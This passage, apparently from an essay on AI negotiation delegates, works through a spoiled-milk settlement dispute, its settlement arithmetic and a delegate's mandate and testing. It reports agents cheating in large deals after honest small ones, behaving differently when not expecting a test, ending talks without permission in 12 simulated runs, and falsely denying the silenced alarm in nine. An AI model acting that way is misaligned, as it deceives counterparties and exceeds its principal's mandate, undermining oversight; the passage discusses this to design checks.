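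An agent may behave well in small deals and cheat in a large one, which Reid and colleagues call "last-mile betrayal". A tester can look for this by running a series of small deals followed by a large one. Time limits also matter, because GPT-5.2 became far more aggressive under a deadline in Payne's simulated crises. In some cases, the tester should also tell the delegate that the negotiation is real, to see whether it behaves differently when it doesn't expect a test.

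### A dispute over spoiled milk

Suppose a dairy loses $1 million of stock when a cold store warms up overnight. The dairy blames the supplier of the store's control software. A trial would cost each side $150,000, and the court would award either the full $1 million or nothing. The supplier has a delegate, and the dairy's manager is deciding whether to use one too.

She first checks which costs the delegate would count. The dairy's lawyers think it has a 70 percent chance of winning, so a trial is worth $700,000 − $150,000 = $550,000. But head office pays the legal fees, so a delegate scored only on the money it recovered would value a trial at $700,000. She therefore subtracts the fees from its score.

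The supplier thinks the dairy has only a 35 percent chance of winning, so it expects a trial to cost $350,000 + $150,000 = $500,000, which is less than the dairy would accept. Each side is relying on evidence that the other hasn't seen. The dairy's records show the temperature rising long before any alarm, while the supplier's logs show that someone at the dairy silenced the alarm.

Neither firm wants to hand over its files, because the dairy's records reveal its production volumes and the supplier's logs reveal parts of its code. They sign a contract to give the files to an independent engineer, who will report only on the alarm, and only if both firms submit their files. The engineer finds that the alarm went off forty minutes late and that a dairy worker then silenced it. Both legal teams now put the dairy's chance of winning at 50 percent. A trial would be worth $350,000 to the dairy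 and cost the supplier $650,000, so both firms would do better with any settlement within the $300,000 range between those figures.

The manager then looks for anything that could upset the balance. The supplier can switch off the software in the dairy's other cold stores. The dairy would lose $20,000 a day for the ten days it would take to install a replacement, so it might accept up to $200,000 less to get the service back. The manager is tempted to replace the software and sue before the supplier can switch it off. Instead, she proposes that neither firm stop service or payment without 14 days' notice, which is long enough to install a replacement.

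Both firms are subject to the same courts, which can enforce a settlement but might not restore the service within ten days. The supplier therefore puts $250,000 in escrow and will forfeit the money if it cuts off the service without notice. The dairy pays its software fees in advance. The supplier also removes its delegate's access to the shutdown controls, so the dairy doesn't have to rely on the delegate's mandate.

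Next, the manager considers publicly binding the dairy to accept no less than $600,000. She expects to settle for $500,000 if neither side binds itself, so this would gain the dairy $100,000. But if the supplier has bound itself to pay no more than $400,000, they will go to trial, where the dairy will average $350,000, or $50,000 less than it could have accepted. Binding the dairy is therefore worthwhile if she thinks the supplier is less than two-thirds likely to have bound itself.

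The supplier faces the same choice. If each side binds itself two-thirds of the time, they will go to trial in 44 percent of cases and the dairy will average about $433,000. The firms agree that each will keep the power to withdraw any demand. Neither side would gain by secretly breaking this agreement, because a binding demand pressures an opponent only if the opponent knows about it.

The dairy's owner also wants a public apology, which the supplier can only make or refuse. She would give up $60,000 for it, but it would cost the supplier $300,000 in lost business, and she wouldn't get one at trial. If the mandate made the apology compulsory, the dairy could accept as little as $290,000, but the supplier would pay at most $350,000. The range of payments both sides would accept would shrink from $300,000 to $60,000. The manager asks the owner about this before the supplier can offer money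 for her silence, and the owner says a private letter would be enough.

The manager can now write a mandate:

| Power | What the dairy's delegate may do |
|---|---|
| Reveal | Discuss the engineer's report, but not the dairy's minimum, and say nothing false |
| Concede | Go down to $450,000 without asking |
| Promise | Draft a settlement, which the manager must sign |
| Threaten | Say that the dairy will sue if talks fail |
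| Ask | Consult the manager before going below $450,000, adding a new term or ending talks |

She tests the delegate in 300 simulated versions of the dispute. It settles 288 of them, for an average of $470,000, and ends talks without asking her in the other 12. She can fix this by having the system keep talks open until she approves ending them. But in nine negotiations the delegate also says that nobody silenced the alarm, which contradicts the engineer's report. She has no filter that would reliably catch such a statement.

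If the supplier broke off talks over the lie, and the lie also cut the dairy's chance at trial to 40 percent, the dairy would average $250,000 instead of $470,000. A 3 percent chance of losing that $220,000 costs $6,600 on average, and a lawyer could check every message for about $5,000. The manager therefore decides to use the model as an adviser and have the lawyer send the offers. The dairy also makes several hundred claims a year against haulage firms, worth about $400 each. Checking the messages for those claims would cost more than the claims are worth, so she plans to test a delegate on those claims next.
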